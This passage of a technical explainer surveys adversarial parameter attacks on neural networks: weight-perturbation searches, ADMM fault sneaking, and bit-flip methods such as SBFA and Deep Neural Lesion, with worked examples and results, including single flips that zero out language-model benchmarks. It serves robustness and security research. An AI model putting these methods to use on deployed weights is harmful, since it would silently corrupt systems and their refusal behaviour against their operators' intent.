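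The effect of changing even one layer can be hard to calculate because later ReLU units switch on and off. For example, a unit that outputs ReLU(w·x − 1) with x = 0.75 is off at w = 1 and stays off until w passes about 1.33. The gradient with respect to w is therefore zero at w = 1, although raising w to 2 would produce an output of 0.5.

Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute the difficulty of repair, the task of finding a small weight change that corrects known errors, to this switching. They add a second copy of the network that fixes which units are on, so that finding a change to any one layer is again a linear programme. An attacker who can only overwrite stored weights can't add this copy, because doing so changes the architecture.

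### How hard is a change to one layer?

Goldberger and colleagues converted the one-layer problem into ReLU verification by treating the unknown weight changes as the inputs of a new network. ReLU verification is the problem of deciding whether any input from a given set can make a fixed network produce a given kind of output. It is NP-complete, but the conversion only shows that existing verification software can solve the one-layer problem. Proving that the one-layer problem is hard requires converting a known hard problem into it.

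In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) builds a ReLU network from a logical formula made of m clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold. Deciding whether all the clauses can hold together is a standard NP-complete problem. The network's inputs represent true (1) and false (0), and its output is the number of clauses they satisfy. Rounding inputs between 0 and 1 to whole values never lowers the output.

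Wurm uses this network to study changes to inputs, but one extra layer turns it into a problem about weights:

1. Give the network a constant input of 1, and pass it through a new layer whose weights take the place of the original inputs.
2. Set all those weights to 0.5. At that setting, Wurm's network outputs 0.
3. Treat this output as the wrong class's logit, and fix the correct class's logit at m − 0.5. The model now classifies its one input correctly.
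4. Let the attacker change each weight in the new layer by up to 0.5. If all the clauses can hold together, some allowed change raises the wrong class's logit to m, and the wrong class wins. If they can't, that logit never exceeds m − 1, and the correct class always wins.

Deciding whether an attack exists within an ℓ∞ budget is NP-hard, even for one input and one writable layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur likewise describe exact one-layer repair as NP-hard.

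The hardness argument uses networks designed to encode logic puzzles, unlike the networks people train. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) tests whether the hardness depends on precise parameter values by adding random noise to every parameter before the verifier starts. Even then, no exact verification algorithm is fast on average over the noise, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. This is only an analogy for parameter attacks, because the verifier searches over inputs rather than weights. It also doesn't show that trained networks are hard to verify exactly.

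*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) reports that repair methods based on verification, which are exact, did not scale beyond a few hundred neurons.

### How hard are changes to several layers?

Evans and Tanner give an exact formula, under certain assumptions, for the smallest change to one layer that produces chosen logits, but they say that no such formula exists for several layers.

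Wurm proved a stronger result for this case. Suppose each parameter can move within its own range, and the attacker wants the network's outputs to satisfy certain linear equations. Deciding whether the attacker can succeed is ∃ℝ-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and possibly harder.

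The problem is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks with no ReLU units, where comparable questions about inputs are linear programmes, which are easy to solve. The difficulty comes from multiplying one unknown weight by a value that depends on another, as in w₁ × w₂. The problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even when the allowed parameter ranges shrink as the network grows.

This theorem doesn't quite describe an attack, because it is about solving a set of equations, while misclassification requires an inequality. Wurm also proves a version for ReLU networks that comes closer, which implies that deciding whether some allowed change can bring a particular output down to zero is ∃ℝ-complete. If that output is the margin, zero means a tie. But the output in Wurm's construction can never be negative, so the proof depends on reaching zero exactly and doesn't cover an attacker who only needs to get close.

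The proof also requires some parameters to appear in two places in the network, as they do in convolutional layers, which apply the same weights to every part of an image. Wurm leaves open the case where every parameter appears only once, and the case where only one parameter can change.

Training ReLU networks is also ∃ℝ-complete, according to earlier work that Wurm cites. If an attacker has an unlimited budget and has chosen a wrong label for every input, the attack is much the same as training the network on those labels. For an attacker who must stay close to the existing weights, the result about training is only an analogy.

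### Flipping stored bits

An attacker who flips bits can't change a weight gradually, so they have to choose from a very large number of possible sets of flips. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits. Testing the flip of each bit separately, at one per second, would take about 4,000 years, and there are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose five bits.

Flips interact, so testing them one at a time and combining the five worst would not solve the problem. Suppose part of an image filter multiplies two neighbouring pixels, with values 0.9 and 0.8, by weights of 2 and −2, then adds the products to get 0.2. Flipping the sign of the first weight changes the result to −3.4, but flipping both signs gives −0.2, which is much closer to the original. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* describes this effect in real image filters, where a second flip can partly undo the damage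 from the first.

### Inputs the attacker hasn't seen

An attacker who wants errors across all inputs usually has only a sample of them, and the best change for the sample may not be the best change overall. With 100 examples, an accuracy estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Comparing many candidate changes on the same examples makes the estimate for the best-scoring one less reliable, because that change is likely to have benefited from luck.

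Every weight affects the model's output for many inputs, so a change also has effects that the attacker didn't plan. In one of Goldberger and colleagues' experiments, the smallest ℓ1 change that removed five chosen watermarks removed 80 of the 100, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. But the smallest ℓ∞ change that removed one watermark lowered accuracy on ordinary digits from 97% to 87% on average. These side effects can help an attacker who wants errors everywhere, but a calculation based only on the chosen inputs doesn't account for them.

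### Finding a damaging attack is easier than finding the best one

If no budget limits the changes to a model's parameters, an attacker can do serious damage without any data or search. Suppose a ten-class model is 95% accurate, and the attacker moves each class's final-layer weights and bias to the next class. Every prediction that was correct is now wrong, so the error rate is at least 95%, but the attack changes many weights.

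Small parameter changes can also destroy a model's accuracy without being the most harmful ones possible. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* reports that flipping up to 100,000 random sign bits did not consistently reduce the accuracy of many image classifiers. But two sign flips chosen by a simple rule reduced a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model's accuracy from 78% to 0%, and the attack did not require proof that they were the most harmful pair.

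The hardness results therefore offer a defender little protection, because an attacker needs only one change that does enough damage. They matter more to someone who wants to know how much change a model can tolerate. A successful attack of size 0.6 proves that the smallest successful change is no larger than 0.6, but it could be far smaller. If a search finds no attack, the model may be robust, or the search may have missed one.

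## How is it solved when many weights can change slightly?

An attacker who can change every weight slightly usually replaces the loss with a linear estimate based on its gradient. Near the original parameters, the loss rises by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where gᵢ is the slope for weight i and δᵢ is the change to that weight. This sum is easy to maximise exactly, unlike the true loss.

### Solving the budget form in one step

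Take a model with two weights whose gradient is (0.3, −0.4), and a budget of ε = 0.1. The predicted rise in loss is 0.3δ₁ − 0.4δ₂, and the best change depends on the limit:

| Limit | Best change | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 size of at most 0.1 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.05 |
| ℓ∞ size of at most 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.07 |
| One weight, moved by at most 0.1 | (0, −0.1) | 0.04 |

With an ℓ2 budget, the change should point in the same direction as the gradient, because any movement perpendicular to it uses some of the budget without raising the estimate. The gradient has length 0.5, so the attacker scales it by 0.1/0.5. In general, δ = εg/‖g‖₂, and the predicted rise is ε times the gradient's length.

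An ℓ∞ budget limits each weight separately, so every weight can move the full 0.1, upwards if its slope is positive and downwards if its slope is negative. The predicted rise is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, here 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.07.

If only n weights can change, the attacker keeps the n slopes with the largest absolute values, sets the others to zero and applies the same rule to the result. Sun and colleagues prove that this is the best choice for the straight-line estimate under any ℓp budget with p ≥ 1, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The size of the changes must also be limited, because the estimate grows without bound if even one weight can move any distance.

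Choosing the fewest weights was NP-hard in the set cover example, but here the attacker only has to sort the weights by their estimated effect. The straight-line estimate ignores interactions between weights, which makes it less accurate but means that the best group of n weights is the n best individual weights. Most of the computing time goes into the gradient, which requires a pass through the data.

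### Why random changes do so little

Suppose a million weights all have the same slope, and each moves by the same small amount. If every weight moves in the direction that raises the loss, the million contributions add up. If each direction is random, most of the contributions cancel, and the sum is typically about the size of 1,000 contributions, because the spread of a sum of random signs grows with the square root of their number. That is 0.1% of the total when every weight moves to raise the loss, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

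A random change of fixed ℓ2 size typically produces 1/√k of the largest possible rise, where k is the number of weights. For ResNet-34, an image classifier with about 22 million weights, that would be about 0.02%.

Sun and colleagues tested 10,000 random changes to the weights of a small language model. They estimated that a gradient-based change of the same size would raise the loss by 0.044. By comparison, 99.5% of the random changes moved the loss by less than 0.00007, which is over 600 times smaller. That 0.00007 limit is still nearly three times what the slope alone predicts.

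Larger random changes do cause damage, because of curvature. At a minimum, the loss rises whichever way a weight moves, so these increases don't cancel. If every weight moves up or down by s at random, the expected rise is s²/2 times the sum of the curvatures along the individual weights. This is negligible when s is tiny but grows with the square of s.

### How close is one step to the best change?

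Sun and colleagues prove that the one-step solution is nearly optimal if the budget is small enough. They make three assumptions about the loss:

- It is convex within the budget.
- It is L-smooth within the budget, meaning that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved.
- Its gradient at the original parameters has a length G that is greater than zero.

For an ℓ2 budget covering every weight, their proof gives

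(largest possible rise) / (rise from the one-step change) ≤ 1 + Lε / (2G)

A convex loss never falls below its straight-line estimate, so the one-step change raises it by at least εG. A smooth loss exceeds that estimate by at most Lε²/2 within the budget, so no allowed change can raise it by more than εG + Lε²/2. Dividing this upper limit by εG gives the bound, which approaches 1 as ε shrinks.

Suppose the true rise in loss in the two-weight example is 0.3δ₁ − 0.4δ₂ + 10δ₁², which is convex with L = 20. With a budget of 0.1, the one-step change raises the loss by 0.086 instead of the predicted 0.05. The best change, about (0.098, −0.018), raises it by 0.133, or 55% more than the one-step change. Under the bound, the best change could have raised the loss by up to three times as much as the one-step change. With a budget of 0.001, it can raise the loss by at most 2% more.

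Deep networks can break each of these assumptions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that the loss of trained language models curves downwards in some directions. In that case the loss is not convex, however small the neighbourhood. ReLU units break smoothness because the gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off.

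Training also shrinks G, which weakens the bound. Suppose the loss actually rose by 0.01δ₂ + 10δ₁². The gradient at zero change would be (0, 0.01), so the one-step change would move only the second weight. Moving that weight by 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.001, while moving the first weight by the same amount would raise it by 0.1, 100 times as much.

The guarantee is much weaker for ℓ∞ budgets. When every weight can change, the proof gives a bound of 1 + Lkε/(2G), because small changes to k weights can add up to a long distance. With 22 million weights and a limit of 0.001 on each, the bound is 1 + 11,000 × L/G, which is useful only if L is thousands of times smaller than G. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect the one-step method to work at this scale, so the case for it depends on experiments.

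### The ImageNet test

Sun and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in 2020, on a ResNet-34 that classified 72.5% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They let every weight change, but only by a limited amount.

| Largest change to any weight | Accuracy after one-step change | Accuracy after random change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 62.2% | within 0.1 points of 72.5% |
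| 0.001 | 22.2% | within 0.1 points of 72.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Random changes had to be about ten times as large to do comparable damage. When only 100 weights could change, by up to 1 each, the one-step change still reduced accuracy to 0.1%, while changing randomly chosen weights in random directions had almost no effect.

The ImageNet figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve on unseen images. To save computing time, Sun and colleagues calculated the gradient on the same images they used to measure accuracy. They did not do this in their other tests, where the results were often just as severe. On CIFAR-10, an attack with a limit of 0.001 cut another ResNet-34's accuracy from 94.3% to 36.1%.

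The same limit did less damage to other networks. It had almost no effect on an LSTM language model, which has an older design, and lowered a translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, only from 35.3 to 33.6. A limit of 0.01 reduced the translation score to 0.2.

Vulnerability also varied within networks. Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers, were the most sensitive part of both ResNet-34 and the translation model. Sun and colleagues suggest that a slight change in scale there can disturb every later layer.

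### Taking several smaller steps

The one-step method measures the gradient only at the original parameters, so its direction can become wrong as the parameters move. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization*, measure it again after each of many smaller steps:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient at θ + δ on a small batch of data.
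3. Add the one-step solution for a small step size, α.
4. If δ now breaks a limit, replace it with the closest change that doesn't. For an ℓ2 budget, this means shrinking the whole change to length ε. For an ℓ∞ budget, it means cutting each entry back to ε. If only n weights can change, the method first discards all but the n largest entries.
5. Repeat, usually for one pass through the data. The number of steps times α must be at least ε, or the search can't reach the edge of the budget.

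In the curved two-weight example, the first step of size 0.05 leads to (0.03, −0.04). The gradient there is (0.9, −0.4), compared with (0.3, −0.4) at the start, so the second step mostly moves the first weight. Three steps raise the loss by 0.121, compared with 0.086 for the one-step change and a possible maximum of 0.133.

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on larger networks. The table gives accuracy for CIFAR-10, mean average precision for VOC (an object-detection task) and BLEU for English-to-Vietnamese translation. Lower scores mean a more effective attack.

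| Task and budget | Original score | One step | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.1 | 94.5 | 82.8 | 55.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.00005 | 94.5 | 81.0 | 62.6 |
| VOC, ℓ∞ of 0.00005 | 74.9 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| VOC, ℓ∞ of 0.0001 | 74.9 | 52.0 | 43.6 |
| Translation, ℓ∞ of 0.0005 | 30.6 | 30.0 | 6.7 |

In the translation experiment, the one-step method alone would have wrongly suggested that the model tolerated changes of 0.0005. The multi-step method nearly destroyed the model's performance at that limit. The collapse was sudden, since the same method left the score at 29.8 with a limit of 0.0004.

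Taking more steps usually does more damage, but with the smaller VOC budget, one step did more damage than several. This may be because the gradient of a small batch is noisy.

Small random changes also did little harm to the CIFAR-10 network. Adding random noise to every weight left accuracy at 92.5%, even with a standard deviation of 0.005, which is 100 times the ℓ∞ limit at which the multi-step method reduced accuracy to 62.6%.

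Zhang and colleagues developed the search mainly to train models that resist such changes. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) pursues the same goal by comparing training against the steepest direction with training against random noise.

### Minimising the size of the change with ADMM

The fault sneaking attack by Zhao and colleagues uses the penalty form, so it has to reduce the size of the change and the misclassification penalty together. This is hard for gradient methods when size is measured by ℓ0, the number of changed weights, because ℓ0 has no useful gradient. The attack therefore uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard problem into easier ones and solves them in turn.

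They make a second copy of the change, z, and rewrite the problem as

minimise D(z) + G(θ + δ), subject to z = δ

Here D is the size of the change and G is the sum of the misclassification penalties. D depends only on z and G depends only on δ, so the attacker can work on each separately. A constant, ρ, sets how heavily disagreement between the two copies, z and δ, is penalised, and a running correction, s, accumulates past disagreements. Each round has three steps.

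The first step updates z, starting from v = δ − s. For ℓ0 size, the solution keeps each entry of v whose square is greater than 2/ρ and sets the rest to zero. Keeping an entry adds 1 to the objective because it counts as a changed weight, while setting it to zero adds ρ/2 times its square. With ρ = 8, the threshold on an entry's absolute value is 0.5, so v = (0.7, 0.4, −0.6) gives z = (0.7, 0, −0.6).

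For ℓ2 size, the first step shortens the vector v by 1/ρ, or sets it to zero if its length is less than 1/ρ. With ρ = 8, (0.3, −0.4) shrinks from length 0.5 to 0.375 and becomes (0.225, −0.3). All the entries shrink by the same proportion, so this version doesn't pick out individual weights to leave unchanged.

The second step updates δ to bring the images closer to their required labels. The penalties have no simple exact solution in a deep network, so Zhao and colleagues replace them with straight-line estimates and add a term that discourages large moves. With R images and a constant α that controls this term, the update is

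δ ← [ρ(z + s) + αRδ − (sum of the penalties' gradients)] / (ρ + αR)

This is a weighted average of z + s and the old δ, adjusted in the direction that reduces the penalties.

The third step adds z − δ to the running correction. Consider a single weight with δ = 0.4 and s = 0, where ρ = α = 8, there is one image, and the penalty has a slope of −4:

1. Thresholding gives z = 0, because 0.4 is below 0.5.
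2. The misclassification step gives δ = (0 + 3.2 + 4)/16 = 0.45.
3. The correction becomes s = 0 + 0 − 0.45 = −0.45.

In the next round, v = 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9, which is above the threshold, so the weight stays in the attack. The correction keeps a weight that contributes to the misclassification, even though its first proposed change was too small.

Zhao and colleagues report that ADMM usually converges within a few tens of iterations. But standard convergence proofs require convexity, and neither the ℓ0 size nor a deep network's penalties are convex. The experiments also show that the method can miss much smaller changes. In one test, it changed 222 of the final layer's 2,010 parameters to give one image of a digit a chosen label, with no other images to protect. When it could change only that layer's biases, it succeeded by changing two. Those two changes were also available in the first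 test, so its solution there changed at least 111 times as many parameters as necessary.

Changing the two biases was enough for one image because raising a class's bias raises its logit for every input. This change is too imprecise for several images with different target labels. Changing only the biases also worked for two images but failed for four.

Stored bits can't move gradually in this way, though a variant of ADMM for binary variables can handle them.

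### An untargeted version

The fault sneaking attack was targeted, because the attacker chose a wrong label for each image. For an image with target class t, its penalty is

c × max(highest logit of any class except t − logit of t, 0)

where c is the weight on that image. The penalty reaches zero when class t ties with or beats every other class. To make the attack untargeted, the attacker can replace this with

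c × max(logit of the correct class − highest logit of any other class, 0) = c × max(γ, 0)

This is the hinge on the margin from the earlier three-class example. Adding a small positive constant to γ inside the brackets pushes the prediction past a tie.

Only the gradients in the misclassification step of the algorithm change. The attacker no longer has to choose the wrong labels in advance, because the leading wrong class can change from one round to the next. The search can still settle on a class that requires a larger change than necessary. An attacker who wants errors across all inputs would apply the misclassification term to a large sample of images and drop the penalties that protect other labels. Zhao and colleagues did not test an untargeted version.

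### What the fault sneaking attack costs

At best, the attack was hard to notice. When Zhao and colleagues changed the label of one image and protected 999 others, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points on handwritten digits and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. An earlier attack by Liu and colleagues lowered accuracy by at least 3.86 and 2.35 points, respectively, to change one image's label. Accuracy fell far more when Zhao and colleagues' attack changed the labels of 16 images and protected only 34.

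The attack also struggled to cause many chosen errors at once. It almost always succeeded with fewer than ten images, but when Zhao and colleagues targeted more, the number of successes stayed at about ten. They interpret this limit as the model's tolerance for hidden faults.

The limit may come more from the search than from the model. The attack changed only the final layer, which has 200 weights and a bias for each of ten classes. If that layer's inputs for 50 images are linearly independent, some setting of its weights can give those images any logits. A limit of ten would then mean that the search missed a solution, or that the solution was too large to be worth its penalty. Real inputs may be too similar for this argument to apply fully, but the experiments don't establish that only ten faults can be hidden in a model. The limit is also weak evidence about untargeted attacks, which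 are less demanding.

### Small changes to language models

Chen and colleagues recently found the same gap between random and chosen directions in much larger models. They tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and the refusal of harmful requests. They first added random noise to every weight. In Qwen2.5-7B, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015 left the scores for general knowledge and mathematics unchanged, at 76% and 84%. The coding score fell from 88% to 45% at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006.

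They then searched for the most damaging direction with repeated gradient steps, keeping the change's ℓ2 size equal to that of the random noise. All three models lost all four abilities at the smallest size plotted, so we can't tell from the experiment how much smaller a damaging change could be.

Noise of 0.001 on each of Qwen2.5-7B's 7.6 billion weights has a total ℓ2 size of about 87. In a model this large, an attacker limited to the same ℓ2 size can coordinate tiny changes to individual weights to raise the loss far more than random noise does. By the 1/√k rule, a random direction gives only about 0.001% of the rise in loss that the gradient direction gives.

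Chen and colleagues also found that larger models tolerate more random noise. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 withstood nearly twice as much as the 7-billion version, while the 0.5-billion version tolerated little. This is reassuring about accidental noise but not about attacks, because the damaging directions remained steep in every model they searched.

*No Free Efficiency* (2026) applies the multi-step method to image and language models with a much smaller budget. It takes five steps of 0.0002 and keeps the change to each block of weights within an ℓ2 norm of 0.001. It measures how steeply the loss rises around a trained model, so it restores the original weights after every batch and searches again. An attacker would need one change that works on all the batches together, and the loss from that change can't exceed the average of the separate maxima. These measurements can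 therefore overstate the effect of a single stored change.

A change made during training can also grow afterwards. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) changed a language model's weights by 10⁻⁵ at a sensitive moment in training and then let training continue. After 200 more steps, the altered and unaltered models differed in their most likely next token in 35.7% of cases and in 16.2% of their benchmark answers. But the altered model's loss on held-out text stayed close to the unaltered model's, so many of the new predictions were probably about as good as the old ones and would not count as errors.

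## How is it solved when only a few stored bits can change?

Flipping stored bits can change a weight only to certain values, which depend on the number format. Most methods estimate the damage from each possible flip, test the flips with the highest estimates on a copy of the model, and keep the most damaging ones. In large language models, such a search can find a single flip that reduces a benchmark score to zero.

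### How bits encode a weight

A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. If s, e and m are the whole numbers that these three groups represent, the value is usually

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

The weight 0.5 has s = 0, e = 14 and m = 0. A single flip can change it slightly or enormously:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
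| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.500488 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

Many language models use another 16-bit format, BF16, which has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. Flipping the highest exponent bit in BF16 turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

If a flip leaves every exponent bit at 1, the result is infinity or "not a number" (NaN), which can spread through the calculation and stop the program. For example, flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 1.5 in 32-bit format gives NaN, although *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) reports the result as about 3.1 × 10³⁸.

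Developers often compress weights to 8-bit integers (INT8) to save memory. Each weight becomes a whole number of steps, with one step size per layer. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the sign bit is worth −128 steps and the other seven bits are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping the sign bit therefore shifts the weight by 128 steps instead of negating it. A weight of 5 becomes −123, while a weight of 127 becomes −1, which is almost the same as deleting it.

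Some 4-bit formats use a lookup table in which the order of the codes doesn't match the order of the values. In an example from Xu and colleagues, flipping the top bit of a zero gives minus zero, which leaves the value unchanged, but flipping another bit gives 8.

### Choosing 0 or 1 for each bit

Let b be the list of original bits and b̂ the altered list. If the attacker can make at most k flips, the budget form is

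maximise L(θ(b̂)), subject to b̂ᵢ ∈ {0, 1} for every i, and Σ(b̂ᵢ − bᵢ)² ≤ k

Each term of the sum is 1 for a flipped bit and 0 for an unflipped one, so the sum is the number of flipped bits, or the Hamming distance between the two lists.

An INT8 weight is a weighted sum of its bits. If the attacker changes only the final layer, the logits are therefore linear in the bits, as they were in the weights in the easy version of the problem, but each bit must be 0 or 1. The solution to a linear programme might flip half of a sign bit to shift the weight by 64 steps, which is impossible in memory. Rounding down leaves the weight unchanged, and rounding up moves it twice as far as the solution required. Floating-point weights are harder still, because the exponent bits multiply the rest of the number instead of adding to it.

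### Progressive bit search

The first widely used method was progressive bit search, which Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, developed for image classifiers. It makes the locally best choice in each round:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch of data, and convert it into a slope for each bit.
2. In each layer, flip the few bits with the most promising slopes, record the loss and restore the bits.
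3. Find the layer where the loss rose most, and make its flips permanent.
4. Repeat with the altered weights until accuracy is low enough.

For example, suppose an INT8 weight is 5 and the loss falls by 0.02 for each step the weight rises. Flipping the sign bit would lower the weight by 128 steps and raise the estimated loss by 2.56. Flipping the bit worth 4, which is on, would lower the weight by 4 steps and raise the estimated loss by only 0.08. The bit worth 64 is off, so flipping it would raise the weight by 64 steps and reduce the estimated loss by 1.28.

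These estimates are linear extrapolations over a large change in a parameter, so the second step checks them against the actual loss. If no single flip raises the loss, the search tries combinations of two or more, as *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) explains. The search can still choose a flip that later proves to be a poor choice. In some of Rakin and colleagues' runs, it flipped the same bit twice, which used up two flips and restored the bit's original value.

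The method was effective against the image classifiers of its time. A comparison in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* reports that it removed 99.6% of AlexNet's ImageNet accuracy with 17 bit flips and 99.8% of MobileNet-V2's with three.

Recomputing the gradient between rounds is important. When Xu and colleagues attacked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a similar search, two rounds of ten flips severely reduced its accuracy, but choosing 20 or even 50 flips from a single gradient did not.

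### Turning the integer problem into a continuous one

*Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) optimises all the bits together instead of ranking them one by one. It replaces the requirement that each bit be 0 or 1 with two requirements on continuous numbers.

With two bits, the allowed points are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the corners of a square. The circle through these corners meets the square nowhere else, so a point that lies both in the square and on the circle must be a corner. For V bits, the two conditions are that every b̂ᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and that

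Σ(b̂ᵢ − ½)² = V/4

Bai and colleagues then use ADMM, the method from the fault sneaking attack, to handle the conditions separately. One copy of the bits must stay in the box and another must stay on the sphere. Suppose there are two bits, with current values (0.9, 0.3). These values already lie in the square, so the first copy equals them, and the second copy is the nearest point on the circle, about (1.13, 0.18). Together, the copies pull the values towards the corner (1, 0). Gradient steps on b̂ then reduce both the attack's loss and the difference between b̂ and the copies, and an extra variable enforces the limit on flips.

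The new problem has the same solutions as the old one, but it still isn't easy to solve, because a sphere's surface is not convex. Bai and colleagues can't guarantee that their algorithm converges, although it did in their experiments.

They tested targeted attacks that changed only the final layer. Their attack always succeeded in making an 8-bit ResNet-18 give one ImageNet photograph a chosen label. It needed 7.4 bit flips on average and lowered accuracy on other images by only 0.09 percentage points. *T-BFA*, which ranks bits by gradient, needed 24.6 flips and succeeded 79% of the time. The fault sneaking attack, which they adapted to 8-bit weights, needed 441 flips, perhaps partly because it was originally designed for weights that can take any value.

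An untargeted version could replace the targeted loss with the hinge on the margin. An attacker who wanted errors across all inputs would also drop the term that protects other predictions. Bai and colleagues tested neither change. Scale would be a bigger obstacle, since their attack on one image optimised only the weights of two classes, which take up 8,192 bits in ResNet-18, while an 8-billion-parameter model in INT8 has 64 billion bits.

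### Evolutionary search on language models

An evolutionary algorithm keeps several candidate sets of bit flips and measures the damage each set does. It then combines and randomly alters the best sets to produce new candidates. This can find flips that do damage only in combination, which a search that adds the most damaging flip at each step may miss.

GenBFA, which Das and others published in 2024, applies this approach to language models. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the method first narrows the search to a small group of sensitive weights, then uses an evolutionary search to choose which of their bits to flip. Flipping three bits in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model cut its accuracy on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, from 67% to 0%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 12.6 to about 470,000.

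### SBFA: finding a single flip

Guo and colleagues looked for one flip that would be enough on its own. Their method, SBFA, keeps the altered weight within its layer's original range. It gives each weight the score

|slope of the loss| × largest change that one flip can make within the range

Suppose a layer's weights range from −1 to 1, and a weight of 0.5 has a slope of 0.2. Flipping the sign bit changes the weight to −0.5. This is a change of 1, larger than from any other flip that stays in range, so the score is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

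Scoring every weight would take too long, so SBFA uses an upper bound to skip most of them. No allowed change can exceed the width of the range, here 2, so no score in this layer can exceed twice the absolute slope. The search keeps a list of the 100 highest scores so far and works through each layer from the steepest slope to the shallowest. If the lowest score on the list is 0.15, a weight with an absolute slope below 0.075 can't reach the list, and neither can any later weight in that layer, so the search moves to the next layer.

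On Qwen3-14B, SBFA calculated 15,569 scores instead of 14.8 billion. Scoring every weight would produce the same top 100. SBFA still requires a gradient for every weight.

The score is only a rough guide because it uses absolute values, which don't show whether a flip should raise or lower the loss. In the example, the straight-line estimate is that moving the weight from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the loss by 0.2, but this flip gets the same score as one estimated to raise the loss by 0.2. Guo and colleagues therefore test all 100 candidates on the model. These tests took most of the 18 minutes needed for the Qwen3-14B search on one graphics processor.

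The experiments covered seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, each attacked on both MMLU and SST-2, a two-label sentiment task. An attack counted as successful if accuracy fell below random guessing.

| Bits the attacker could flip | Combinations where one flip succeeded | Accuracy after those flips |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, in BF16 | 14 of 14 | 0% |
| INT8 weights and the parts left in 16-bit format | 14 of 14 | 0–15% |
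| INT8 weights only | 11 of 14 | 0–8% |

The other three INT8 attacks needed three, five and seven flips. INT8 models also had fewer dangerous bits among the candidates. In BF16, between 7 and 62 of the top 100 flips succeeded individually, while successful INT8-only attacks usually had just one or two such flips. Some of the difference arises because these attacks excluded biases and normalisation layers, which the compression software leaves in floating-point format. Including them restored success in all 14 combinations.

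The experiment favoured the attacker because Guo and colleagues measured accuracy on the same 100 examples they used to choose the most damaging flip, and reported the best of three runs. Luck still can't explain the scores of zero, because a model guessing at random among four options would have about one chance in three trillion of getting all 100 questions wrong. Exact-match scoring is a more serious problem, because it counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error.

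Keeping weights in range also helped the older method, progressive bit search. Guo and colleagues ran their own version of it on a 32-bit Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. Without the limit, the program stopped with a numerical error after four flips, when accuracy on SST-2 was still 73%. With the limit, 13 flips reduced accuracy to 1%. The limit helped because it stopped the greedy search from making changes large enough to cause the error, even though a constraint can never improve a true optimum.

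### Deep Neural Lesion: choosing flips without data

The methods above need some data and a copy of the model that the attacker can run. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* presents Deep Neural Lesion (DNL), whose basic version needs only the stored weights. It flips the signs of the largest weights in the first few layers. In image classifiers, it flips at most one weight per filter, because a second flip in the same filter can cancel some of the damage.

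The preference for large weights comes from a curvature estimate. In a fully trained model, the gradient is close to zero, so the rise in loss from changing one weight by δ is roughly half the curvature times δ². A sign flip changes a weight w by −2w, which gives

rise in loss ≈ 2 × w² × curvature

With a curvature of 4, flipping the sign of a weight of 0.5 raises the estimated loss by 2, while flipping a weight of 0.1 raises it by only 0.08. If curvature is similar across a layer, the best choice is the largest weight. Developers use similar reasoning to shrink models by removing the weights that matter least. The preference for early layers is based mainly on experiments, though it makes sense that an error there can affect every later layer.

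A second version runs the model forwards and backwards once on a random input and uses the resulting gradient to refine the ranking. This made the attack much more effective on ResNet-50, an image classifier that started with 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Two flips chosen by weight size and position alone removed 6.6% of that accuracy, leaving about 75%. With the refined ranking, one flip removed 99.4% of it, and two removed 99.8%, leaving about 0.2%.

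The paper reports inconsistent results for the basic version with more flips. Its full results give a loss of 41% after eight flips on ResNet-50, but a comparison with other attacks gives 99.7%. Some classifiers also resisted both versions. For example, ten flips removed only about a quarter of EfficientNet-B7's accuracy.

### How rare are the dangerous bits?

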